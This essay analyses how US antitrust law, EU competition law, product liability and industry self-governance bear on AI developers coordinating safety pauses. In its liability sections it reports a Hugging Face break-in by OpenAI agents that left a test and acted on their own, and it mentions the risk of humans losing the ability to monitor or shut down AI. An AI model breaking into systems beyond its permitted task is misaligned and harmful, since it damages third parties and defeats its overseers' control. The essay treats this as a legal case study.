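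It is also hard to separate safe AI models from dangerous ones. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders. Anthropic gave selected partners access to a preview of Mythos, which they used to strengthen their defences, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). An agreement to hold back such a model would delay repairs as well as attacks. Outsiders also can't easily check a company's reasons for waiting. California could test the car makers' excuse because independent suppliers already had a device that worked. If every leading AI developer joined a pause, nobody would be left outside it to provide such a check.

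A more practical distinction might be between agreements that set a floor and agreements that set a ceiling. The German companies set a ceiling on how clean their cars would be, so none of them could win customers by doing better. If AI developers agree not to release a model until it passes a given test, they set a floor for safety and can still compete above it. A cap on capability is a ceiling. The distinction isn't perfect, since a test that no model can pass would stop releases as effectively as a cap, but a court using it could examine something other than the companies' good intentions.

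Financial motive also matters as evidence. Delay saved the car makers the cost of better equipment. A pause would reduce AI developers' sales at first, but they earn back much of the cost of a model in the months before competitors catch up. A plaintiff would certainly point out that a pact that lengthened those periods could raise the profit on every model.

### Lawful ways to cooperate

Acting alone is the safest course, but companies still have to be careful about what they say in public. The FTC has sometimes treated an "invitation to collude" as unfair competition even when nobody accepted it. In 2006 Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, settled such a case after using a conference call with investors to signal to its only major rival how it wanted to end a price war. Amodei's essay is probably safer, since he asked for the government's permission and didn't set out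 terms for a particular competitor.

Competitors may also lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this rule, known as the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, in two cases in the 1960s. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore draft a compulsory pause together and take it to Congress, but they could not agree to start observing it while they waited for the vote.

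Companies with a specific plan can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to sue, or a similar opinion from the FTC. Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts liked this option. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months and wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The agencies could answer faster if they wanted to. In March 2020 they promised answers within seven days for joint projects dealing with the Covid-19 pandemic. But they can't stop private lawsuits, which are probably what the companies fear most.

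One of the Chamber's experts thought a standards organisation could handle AI safety under existing law. Federal law requires courts to judge recognised standards bodies under the rule of reason, and Felstead's 2025 paper suggests that a shared auditor might qualify as one. Judges have good reason to watch these bodies closely. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic pipe, which they said was dangerous in a fire. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability.

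The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the members notify the government. The Act would suit developers who wanted to build safety tests together, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, as *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains. Felstead would amend it to allow such restrictions when a newly discovered danger triggers them, subject to a time limit and review.

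Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 may already give the president a power similar to an antitrust waiver. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors to meet threats to national defence. Officials supervise the meetings, and companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Nobody has tested whether it would cover an AI slowdown, and using it that way would require an administration that supported one.

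Together, these options give developers fairly wide room for safety research and much less for a pause. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for collective safety work than one might assume from the argument over a waiver. OpenAI and Anthropic used some of that room in 2025, when they tested each other's models, though only ones that were already public.

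### The waiver dispute

Sacks told the companies to stop "pretending" that antitrust law was in their way, but they had been complaining about it long before September. According to Just Security, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had called for government action on the problem for years. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation by Chinese developers. The agencies had added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. This evidence comes from people who want more legal protection, so some scepticism is reasonable. But the companies had an obvious interest in stopping distillation, so they are unlikely to have avoided discussing it just to support a later request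 for a waiver.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It had been among the companies asking the government to act, but two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. These positions are consistent if OpenAI planned to slow down by itself. Coordinating with Anthropic would have carried the same legal risk as the week before.

The administration was unsympathetic. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He called this a personal opinion and noted that Trump would set AI policy. In October Law360 reported that the administration had called the companies' request "moat-digging". But Ferguson doesn't oppose all guidance. In 2024 he voted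 against withdrawing the old guidelines. In 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into replacing them, and groups ranging from RAND to the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for guidance on AI safety.

Hanley and Rao, who called the request for a waiver a ruse, still wanted safety talks and proposed a structure for them to follow until Washington has better leadership. Companies could also reduce their legal risk by keeping minutes, inviting officials, and limiting the talks to technical safety, leaving out prices and release dates. These precautions wouldn't legalise an agreement to pause, but they would make it easier to show that the companies hadn't made one.

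Most of the Chamber's experts took a position between the two camps, rejecting a formal exemption but welcoming guidance. One wanted binding rules on AI instead, arguing that the leading developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another thought any explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope. The Chamber didn't publish the experts' names or say how many took part, so the poll is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of opinion.

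### The Banks-Schiff bill

Congress had been considering a waiver before Amodei asked for one. In June, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding an exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

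A separate bill followed on 23 July, sponsored in the Senate by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents it as a defence against Chinese espionage. But the bill itself, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would also let competitors agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI. By late July it was with the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026).

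The agreement would have to be about one of the security risks in the bill. These include chemical and biological weapons, major damage to infrastructure, theft by hostile states and the loss of people's ability to monitor or shut down an AI system. Autonomous self-improvement counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of the others. Most of Amodei's reasons for pacing would probably qualify, but a slowdown to protect jobs or give schools time to adapt would not.

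Before starting, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a notice naming the risk and describing the restriction, but they wouldn't need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving other ends. The department could still ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove this, or if it could show that their agreement would probably increase the risks overall.

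This gives the companies less protection than the word "exemption" implies. They would often have to defend their motives in court before it protected them, and an internal email welcoming the effect on profits could seriously weaken their defense. A company about to sell shares would find it hard to show that nobody there had considered profits.

The bill is rather loose in other respects. It sets no time limit on a pause, and it would keep the companies' notices secret, so the public might never learn that a restriction existed or how far it went. Its explicit ban on using the exemption to fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts covers only information sharing, not delays. The purpose test should still catch most disguised cartels, but the claim in Just Security that abuse would be "highly unlikely" seems too confident when the terms are secret. The article was written by people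 who had drafted an earlier proposal on the subject and whose institute advised the bill's sponsors.

Latta's June version gave the government more control. Companies would have had to notify both the FTC and the Justice Department, and either agency could have removed their protection by finding that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. But the bill covered only the exchange of information and help to coordinate a delay, while the Senate bill covers the agreement itself. A bill with the Senate's wording on agreements, Latta's powers for the agencies, and public notices would answer more of the critics' objections than either text does.

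### A pause under European law

An American waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe, where competition law can apply to foreign companies' agreements if they affect the European market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly forbids agreements that limit "technical development", and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

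European law is more open to justifications, though. Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts the companies no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow some joint environmental standards, and similar reasoning could perhaps justify an AI safety standard.

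A long pause would have trouble meeting the condition about competition, because a pause long enough to satisfy Amodei would have to include nearly every serious competitor. A pact between Anthropic and OpenAI alone would leave plenty of rivals but gain little time.

### Sacks's claim about antitrust law

Sacks is right that companies need no antitrust waiver if each decides independently to hold back. As far as anyone knows, the companies that paused in 2026 did decide independently, and a much longer pause would need no waiver either if they did the same.

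Sacks is probably also right about companies that watch each other and slow down in parallel without making a deal, but such companies might still have to defend themselves in court. The consumers who sued in September face a difficult case because each company's summer pause had its own causes. Since then, the companies have made such lawsuits easier to write. In November OpenAI publicly proposed that developers agree on capability limits, and Anthropic answered with its own data and suggestions. A plaintiff could call that exchange a negotiation, while the companies would say they were debating public policy.

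Sacks's claim is at best unproven, and more likely wrong, if the companies make an explicit pact. Two leading competitors who promised each other not to build a more capable product would be limiting output or technical development, and their main justification would closely resemble the one the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. They might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, and might even win, but careful lawyers would advise them against signing. Sacks can't remove that risk by telling them to go ahead, because even a written promise from the Justice Department not to sue would leave states and customers free to sue.

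## Product liability as a substitute for rules and approvals

The fifth step of Sacks's argument is that product liability and customers already punish unsafe products. This needs no pact, so it raises no antitrust problem. But this step fails if the developers expect to pay nothing for the harm their models do, or much less than it costs.

### What Sacks and Khan agree on

Lina Khan, with whom Sacks agreed, is from the other side of politics and chaired the FTC under President Biden. The day after Sacks's post, she wrote on X that law enforcers can already "charge companies and their CEOs" for releasing dangerous, unvetted or defective products (Wright, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*, 2026).

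Sacks treats existing law as a reason to refuse an approval process. Khan said only that talk of new legal regimes shouldn't "distract" from the laws already on the books, which doesn't rule out new ones, and in 2023 she wrote a *New York Times* essay titled "We Must Regulate A.I." She also relies more on public enforcers than Sacks, who relies on customers and private lawsuits.

Khan's most original argument was that a developer competes unfairly if it does something dangerous knowing that its rivals may have to copy it. She relied on *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.* (1934). Keppel sold shops boxes of penny sweets with a penny hidden in a few of the wrappers, so some children got their sweet free. Competitors who thought it wrong to sell gambling to children lost business. The Supreme Court let the FTC ban the scheme, although it wasn't a crime, because it pushed rivals towards "a practice which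 they are under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt".

This is close to the prisoner's dilemma that AI developers describe, and the remedy is attractive because an outside authority removes the gain from racing without companies having to agree among themselves. But only the FTC can enforce that part of the law, usually by ordering a company to stop, and victims get no compensation. People in 1934 also broadly agreed that children shouldn't gamble, whereas AI developers don't agree on which training methods are too dangerous. The FTC would have to establish which ones are before it could use the precedent.

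### Negligence, strict liability and design defects

Lawsuits for injury fall under tort law, which in the United States is mostly state law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort law the country's "current default governance mechanism" for frontier AI development.

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. Reasonable care can require more than the industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, in which tugs lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radio receivers to pick up the weather forecast. Most of the industry did without them too, but the court still held the owner responsible because a receiver was cheap compared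 with the cargo. An AI developer that skips a cheap precaution therefore can't safely rely on the defense that every other developer skips it too.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product even if the company was careful. American courts adopted this rule widely in the 1960s, and Ball explains that its supporters wanted companies to pay for the harm their products did to other people. A product can be defective because one item was made incorrectly, because the maker gave inadequate warnings, or because the design is unsafe. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so most claims will be about design or warnings.

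Even under strict liability, a claim over a bad design often depends on whether the company passed up a worthwhile precaution. Many states make the plaintiff show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Someone injured by a model would then have to identify, for example, a better filter and show that it would have prevented the injury. Other states use a less common test, which is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect.

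### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products, and American courts have long been unsure whether software is one. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

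In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, aged 16, sued OpenAI in California over their son's suicide, alleging a defective design, inadequate warnings and negligence. A suit filed that December went further because the victim wasn't a user. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. These cases are difficult even though each has an identifiable victim, a record of the conversations and a defendant that can afford to pay, all of which might be missing from a case about a large cyberattack.

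Constantin points out that from 9 December 2026 a revised European Union directive treats standalone software as a product under strict liability. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or loss of data that they didn't use purely for work. In most member states, a maker also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for AI, since developers don't fully understand how their models work.

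Constantin presents this as Europe making the choice that Sacks recommends, but that is only partly right, because the EU's AI Act also imposes duties on the developers of the largest models before anyone is hurt. Kierans and colleagues note that developers must document their testing and give the EU's AI Office access to it on request. But in 2025 Europe dropped a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain such records.

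### When a precaution is worth its cost

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into algebra. A company owes a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If the precaution only reduces the probability, from P₀ to P₁, the condition is

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

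Suppose a $1 million monitoring system cuts the chance of a $50 million accident from 5% to 1%. The system avoids $2 million of expected harm (0.04 × $50 million), twice what it costs, so the company has a duty to install it. A company that has to pay for its accidents will also want to buy the system, and no official needs to know it exists. Sacks's argument works well for harms of this kind.

Suppose a $4 billion precaution would cut the probability of a $500 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. A loss of that size is within the range Amodei feared from a more capable swarm of agents. The precaution avoids $5 billion of expected harm, so the company has a duty to take it too. But suppose the company can pay at most $150 billion, close to the $146.6 billion of cash and credit that Anthropic listed in its prospectus. Under strict liability, the precaution then saves the company only 0.01 ×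 $150 billion = $1.5 billion in expected damages, which is less than the precaution costs.

A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a company that takes due care owes nothing even if the accident happens. The precaution then saves the whole expected payment of $3 billion (0.02 × $150 billion), which is still less than $4 billion.

| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $50 million | $500 billion |
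| Most the company can pay | All of it | $150 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $1 million | $4 billion |
| Expected harm avoided | $2 million | $5 billion |
| Company's saving under strict liability | $2 million | $1.5 billion |
| Company's saving under negligence | $2.5 million | $3 billion |

The probabilities are illustrative, and the estimate of what a company can pay is crude. Anthropic's shares are worth far more than its cash, though much of that value would disappear after a disaster of this size. Its managers may also care about catastrophes for reasons other than money. Still, the financial threat stops growing once damages exceed $150 billion. A company in this position faces the same expected bill for a botnet that causes $500 billion in damage as for human extinction, and no one could sue after extinction.

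### The Hugging Face break-in as a lawsuit

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the break-in at Hugging Face the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*), but it is less clear which law would make OpenAI pay.

Product liability in the narrow sense is a poor fit because OpenAI had not sold or supplied the agents to anyone. This gap could grow if, as Kierans and colleagues expect, developers use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with explosives. If courts accepted the comparison, a developer would be strictly liable even if it never sold the model.

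Negligence fits better. Ball is generally sceptical of lawsuits as a way to govern frontier development, but he wrote more than a year before the incident that if an OpenAI model escaped a test and began defrauding people online, the company "could and likely should" be liable. Hugging Face would have unusually good evidence, because OpenAI's own technical report describes what the agents did and Axios reported that the company had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Those signs would help show that the danger was foreseeable.

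Damages would be hard to recover because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so Hugging Face would probably have to argue that the agents had damaged its property. A federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000. But most of its provisions require knowing or intentional conduct, and it bars claims for negligently designed software. Whether a company "intends" a break-in that its agents chose by themselves is a new question.

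OpenAI could pay a hypothetical $5 million award to Hugging Face with less than an hour's revenue. Its two-week training pause surely cost more. A court would compensate Hugging Face for the small harm the agents did, not for what a more capable swarm might do next time.

### Misuse, proof and delay

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in a 1984 paper that Ball cites. Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and it is often cheaper to administer because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue. Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability, but the worst harms would exceed the developers' assets and might be hard to trace, which favors regulation. Shavell thought that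 societies should generally use both liability and regulation.

Tracing a harm to its cause is difficult even when a person closely supervises the AI system. Kierans and colleagues describe medical cases in which a doctor reviews an AI system's advice and the patient is then injured. Plaintiffs struggle to show whether the doctor or the software was at fault. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, plaintiffs would have to find out which model the attackers used and whether another model would have worked as well. The developer would hold most of the records. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, there might be no records at all.

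The attackers would also share the blame, but they would probably have no money. Ball argues that developers shouldn't be liable when customers misuse their models, because AI is a platform technology like electricity or the telephone network, and people don't sue the phone company over a fraudulent call. The usual test of whether the harm was foreseeable doesn't help much, since almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence. Ball compares the developer to someone who sells water from a spring that gives apes human intelligence, and who would be liable for everything anyone did with it. Plaintiffs also tend to pursue the richest defendant. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball thinks an injured person would find Anthropic the easiest target.

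The comparison with telephones is limited because a phone company can't easily recognise a fraudulent call, while an AI company can screen requests and refuse to help someone make a pathogen. Kierans and colleagues prefer the comparison with nuclear operators, who are liable for harm caused by outsiders if their security was inadequate. A workable rule might hold developers responsible for misuse they could have prevented at reasonable cost. But judges and juries would have to decide what was reasonable, and Ball objects that they have no particular expertise in AI.

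Courts are also slow. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, as Garcia's did, and leave little guidance for the next company. Ball adds that only about half of the money paid out in tort litigation reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the government's compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. For most accidents, late compensation is much better than none. For a catastrophe, nearly all the benefit of liability would have to come from deterrence, which the company's limited assets weaken.

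### Punitive damages, insurance and records

In the 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI*, Weil proposes using punitive damages in smaller accidents to charge companies for the catastrophes they risked. Suppose a near miss like the Hugging Face break-in revealed a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster, and the company could pay at most $150 billion. The expected damage it couldn't pay for would be 0.01 × ($500 billion − $150 billion) = $3.5 billion. Punitive damages of that size would give the company a reason to prevent such a disaster.

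Existing law doesn't allow anything like this. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. On a $5 million loss, an award of nine times the compensation would be $45 million, about 1/78 of what Weil's reasoning requires. Courts may consider potential harm to the plaintiff, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Supreme Court forbade juries to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case, who would be nearly all the victims in a catastrophe.

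Compulsory insurance would instead increase the money available to pay damages. In the catastrophe example above, a company would need $50 billion of cover before the $4 billion precaution paid for itself under negligence, and $250 billion under strict liability. The insurer would also have to see the precaution and lower the premium in return. For comparison, the insurance pool for American nuclear power stations is roughly $16 billion. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at that amount, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident can do. Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to exclude them from some policies.

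Kierans and colleagues have more confidence in records. They want developers to document their tests and safety decisions throughout development, which would help a careful company defend itself and help victims prove what went wrong. They think voluntary standards already have legal force, because courts can use them to decide what counts as reasonable care. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, suggests in one of its standards that developers have a plan to halt work on a system whose risks are unacceptable. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without such a plan already breaches its duty of care. That seems too strong, since a court could treat the standard as evidence without being bound by it, and a plaintiff would still have to show that the missing plan led to the injury.

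Fear of lawsuits can also discourage record-keeping, because plaintiffs can demand the documents. A company might reasonably write down less, or promise less, unless the law requires every company to keep the same records. So the remedies that seem most useful, compulsory insurance and a duty to document, both require new legislation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough.

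### Would an approval process displace lawsuits?

Official approval can displace liability, as Sacks suggested. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient was injured when a balloon catheter burst. The Supreme Court barred the patient's design claims because federal officials had approved the device and a federal statute overrode conflicting state requirements. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), federal approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a lawsuit by a musician who lost an arm after being injected with the drug.

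Aviation is probably the most relevant precedent, because Amodei proposed in June that the government should have power to block unsafe models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. The agency certifies aircraft designs before anyone may sell them. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court let a pilot's widow sue over the design of an engine the agency had certified, so approval and liability can coexist if Congress writes the statute that way. Approval might still persuade some juries that a company had been careful, and Ball notes that many states have given companies a defence if they complied with federal standards.

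A federal law could also displace state lawsuits by accident. The draft Great American AI Act would override state rules "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years, but not state laws of general applicability, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Ordinary negligence law should therefore survive. OpenAI's own plan for federal rules, published in June, explains how it would override state law in far more detail than it describes the tests and institutions that would replace state law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

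### Did the companies ask for an exemption?

Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make AI's creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). Six days later Bessent told CNBC that the companies had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a "liability shield". (This is Evan Hubinger's estimate, though Pringle reports it as at most 10%, not more than 10%.)

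Anthropic's published positions don't support the charge. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) says that complying with federal rules should not "itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". The framework would also preserve injury claims under state common law. Amodei didn't mention product liability in his September essay, and protection from lawsuits isn't among the five principles for legislation in the November sequel. The companies did want an exemption from what Law360 calls "antitrust liability", and Bessent may have confused that with product liability.

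The charge fits OpenAI better, though for its position in the spring rather than in September. That spring it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability when a frontier model caused "critical harm", according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. The term covered death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, including harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer would lose the protection if it had acted intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it would also have to publish safety and transparency reports, as Tolomia (2026) explains in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. But it could skip the safety protocol for a new model that it didn't expect to differ materially from one already assessed, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI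 backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would make developers liable for certain harms to children. OpenAI said that SB 3444 would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", since people who run highly dangerous activities usually have to pay for the harm they cause, whatever their state of mind. The bill would have removed liability for the very harms that developers are already least able to pay for. Experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass, but OpenAI's support for it shows that a company can ask for a safe harbour without asking for an approval process.

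### Ball's bargain

Ball's April 2025 plan, a form of co-regulation, would require developers to do considerably more to earn protection. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that chose to join and met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would receive a safe harbour from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards to stop them from competing on leniency.

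The protection is narrower than the Illinois bill's. It wouldn't cover civil rights or consumer protection law, and since it applies only to misuse by customers, it shouldn't cover a case like Hugging Face, where no customer was involved. Ball wants certification because lawsuits decide standards one accident at a time and one bad ruling could set American AI back by months. Critics can reply that the plan gives up the threat of lawsuits in an area where developers have useful control, and that the exchange is worthwhile only if the certifiers are strict. An optional scheme also offers little to a developer that doesn't expect victims to win in court. Ball wrote the proposal before taking a post at OpenAI, so it isn't evidence of what the company wanted.

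### Suing before the damage

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

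The suit avoids the problem of late payment, because under that law a judge can order a company to stop but can't award damages. It also resembles Khan's theory, except that private parties can bring the case. They must show that they have lost money or property, and in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that staff time an organisation diverts to counter a harmful practice can count as such a loss. Getting into court may therefore be easier than persuading a judge to halt an industry based on a forecast.

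A court order against these five companies would solve their antitrust problem, but Moonshot would catch up within a few months. The judge would also have to decide which models are too dangerous, what would make them safe enough to resume, and who should check. Sacks didn't want a regulator to make those decisions.

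## How AI developers govern themselves, and how far they have kept their promises

No regulator is in charge and courts act mostly after harm has occurred, so AI developers largely decide for themselves how safe a model has to be. Since 2023 they have made many written safety promises, some individually and some jointly. The duopoly argument depends on such promises, because two companies can restrain AI by themselves only if they do what they promised.

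The table compares the main arrangements. None of them by itself lets an outsider stop a company from training a model.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | After a breach | Who may join | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Each company | The company, sometimes with evaluators it invites | Bad publicity, and possible fines in California | Each company has its own | The public, as far as the company publishes |
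| Frontier Model Forum | Its members | Nobody outside | No published penalty | Frontier developers that meet its criteria | Mostly members |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, at first | Approved auditors, perhaps the authority too | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House commitment, 29 September 2026 | The companies and the White House | An internal team and an auditor the company picks | No stated penalty | Six companies signed | The company's board |
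| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Governments and companies | National authorities and outside evaluators | No stated penalty | Open to new signatories | The public, for non-sensitive findings |

### Safety frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum

A safety framework is a company's own document listing the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. Before releasing a model that could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to guard the model's weights more closely and filter its answers. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

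The company sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, and it can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. But since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and allowed the state's attorney-general to seek fines if they don't follow it, though the developers still choose most of its contents.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes reports on good practice and pays for safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The forum doesn't publish assessments of whether members have kept their promises.

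### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

These companies also want a body with more power to test and audit. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

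Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the plan's name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. So SAFA did not yet exist in late September. On 20 October, VandeHei and Allen's *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (2026) still described a self-governing structure that the companies were "slowly but surely" creating.

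Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies first wanted federal oversight. According to the fullest account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly objected, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

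SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' existing promises into specific practices, and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of that testing, though some members of the group doubted it had the resources. The group also had not settled who could join. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, and that some people in the industry feared a new barrier to entry.

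The resemblance to FINRA is limited. American brokers generally have to belong to FINRA, which operates under a federal agency's supervision and can fine or expel them. SAFA couldn't compel anyone to join, and a company that disliked its findings could presumably leave. Its power to approve auditors might still be useful, since much of the dispute over outside checking is about who counts as independent. But three of the companies that need auditing would set the auditors' qualifications.

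### The White House commitment

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

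1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports.

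The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026). Trump's signature doesn't protect those meetings from antitrust suits.

The third layer is weaker than it appears, because the auditor has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A developer could pass with modest controls that worked as designed, but might not pass with ambitious ones that sometimes failed. None of the layers sets a threshold at which a model is too dangerous or limits how fast a company may advance.

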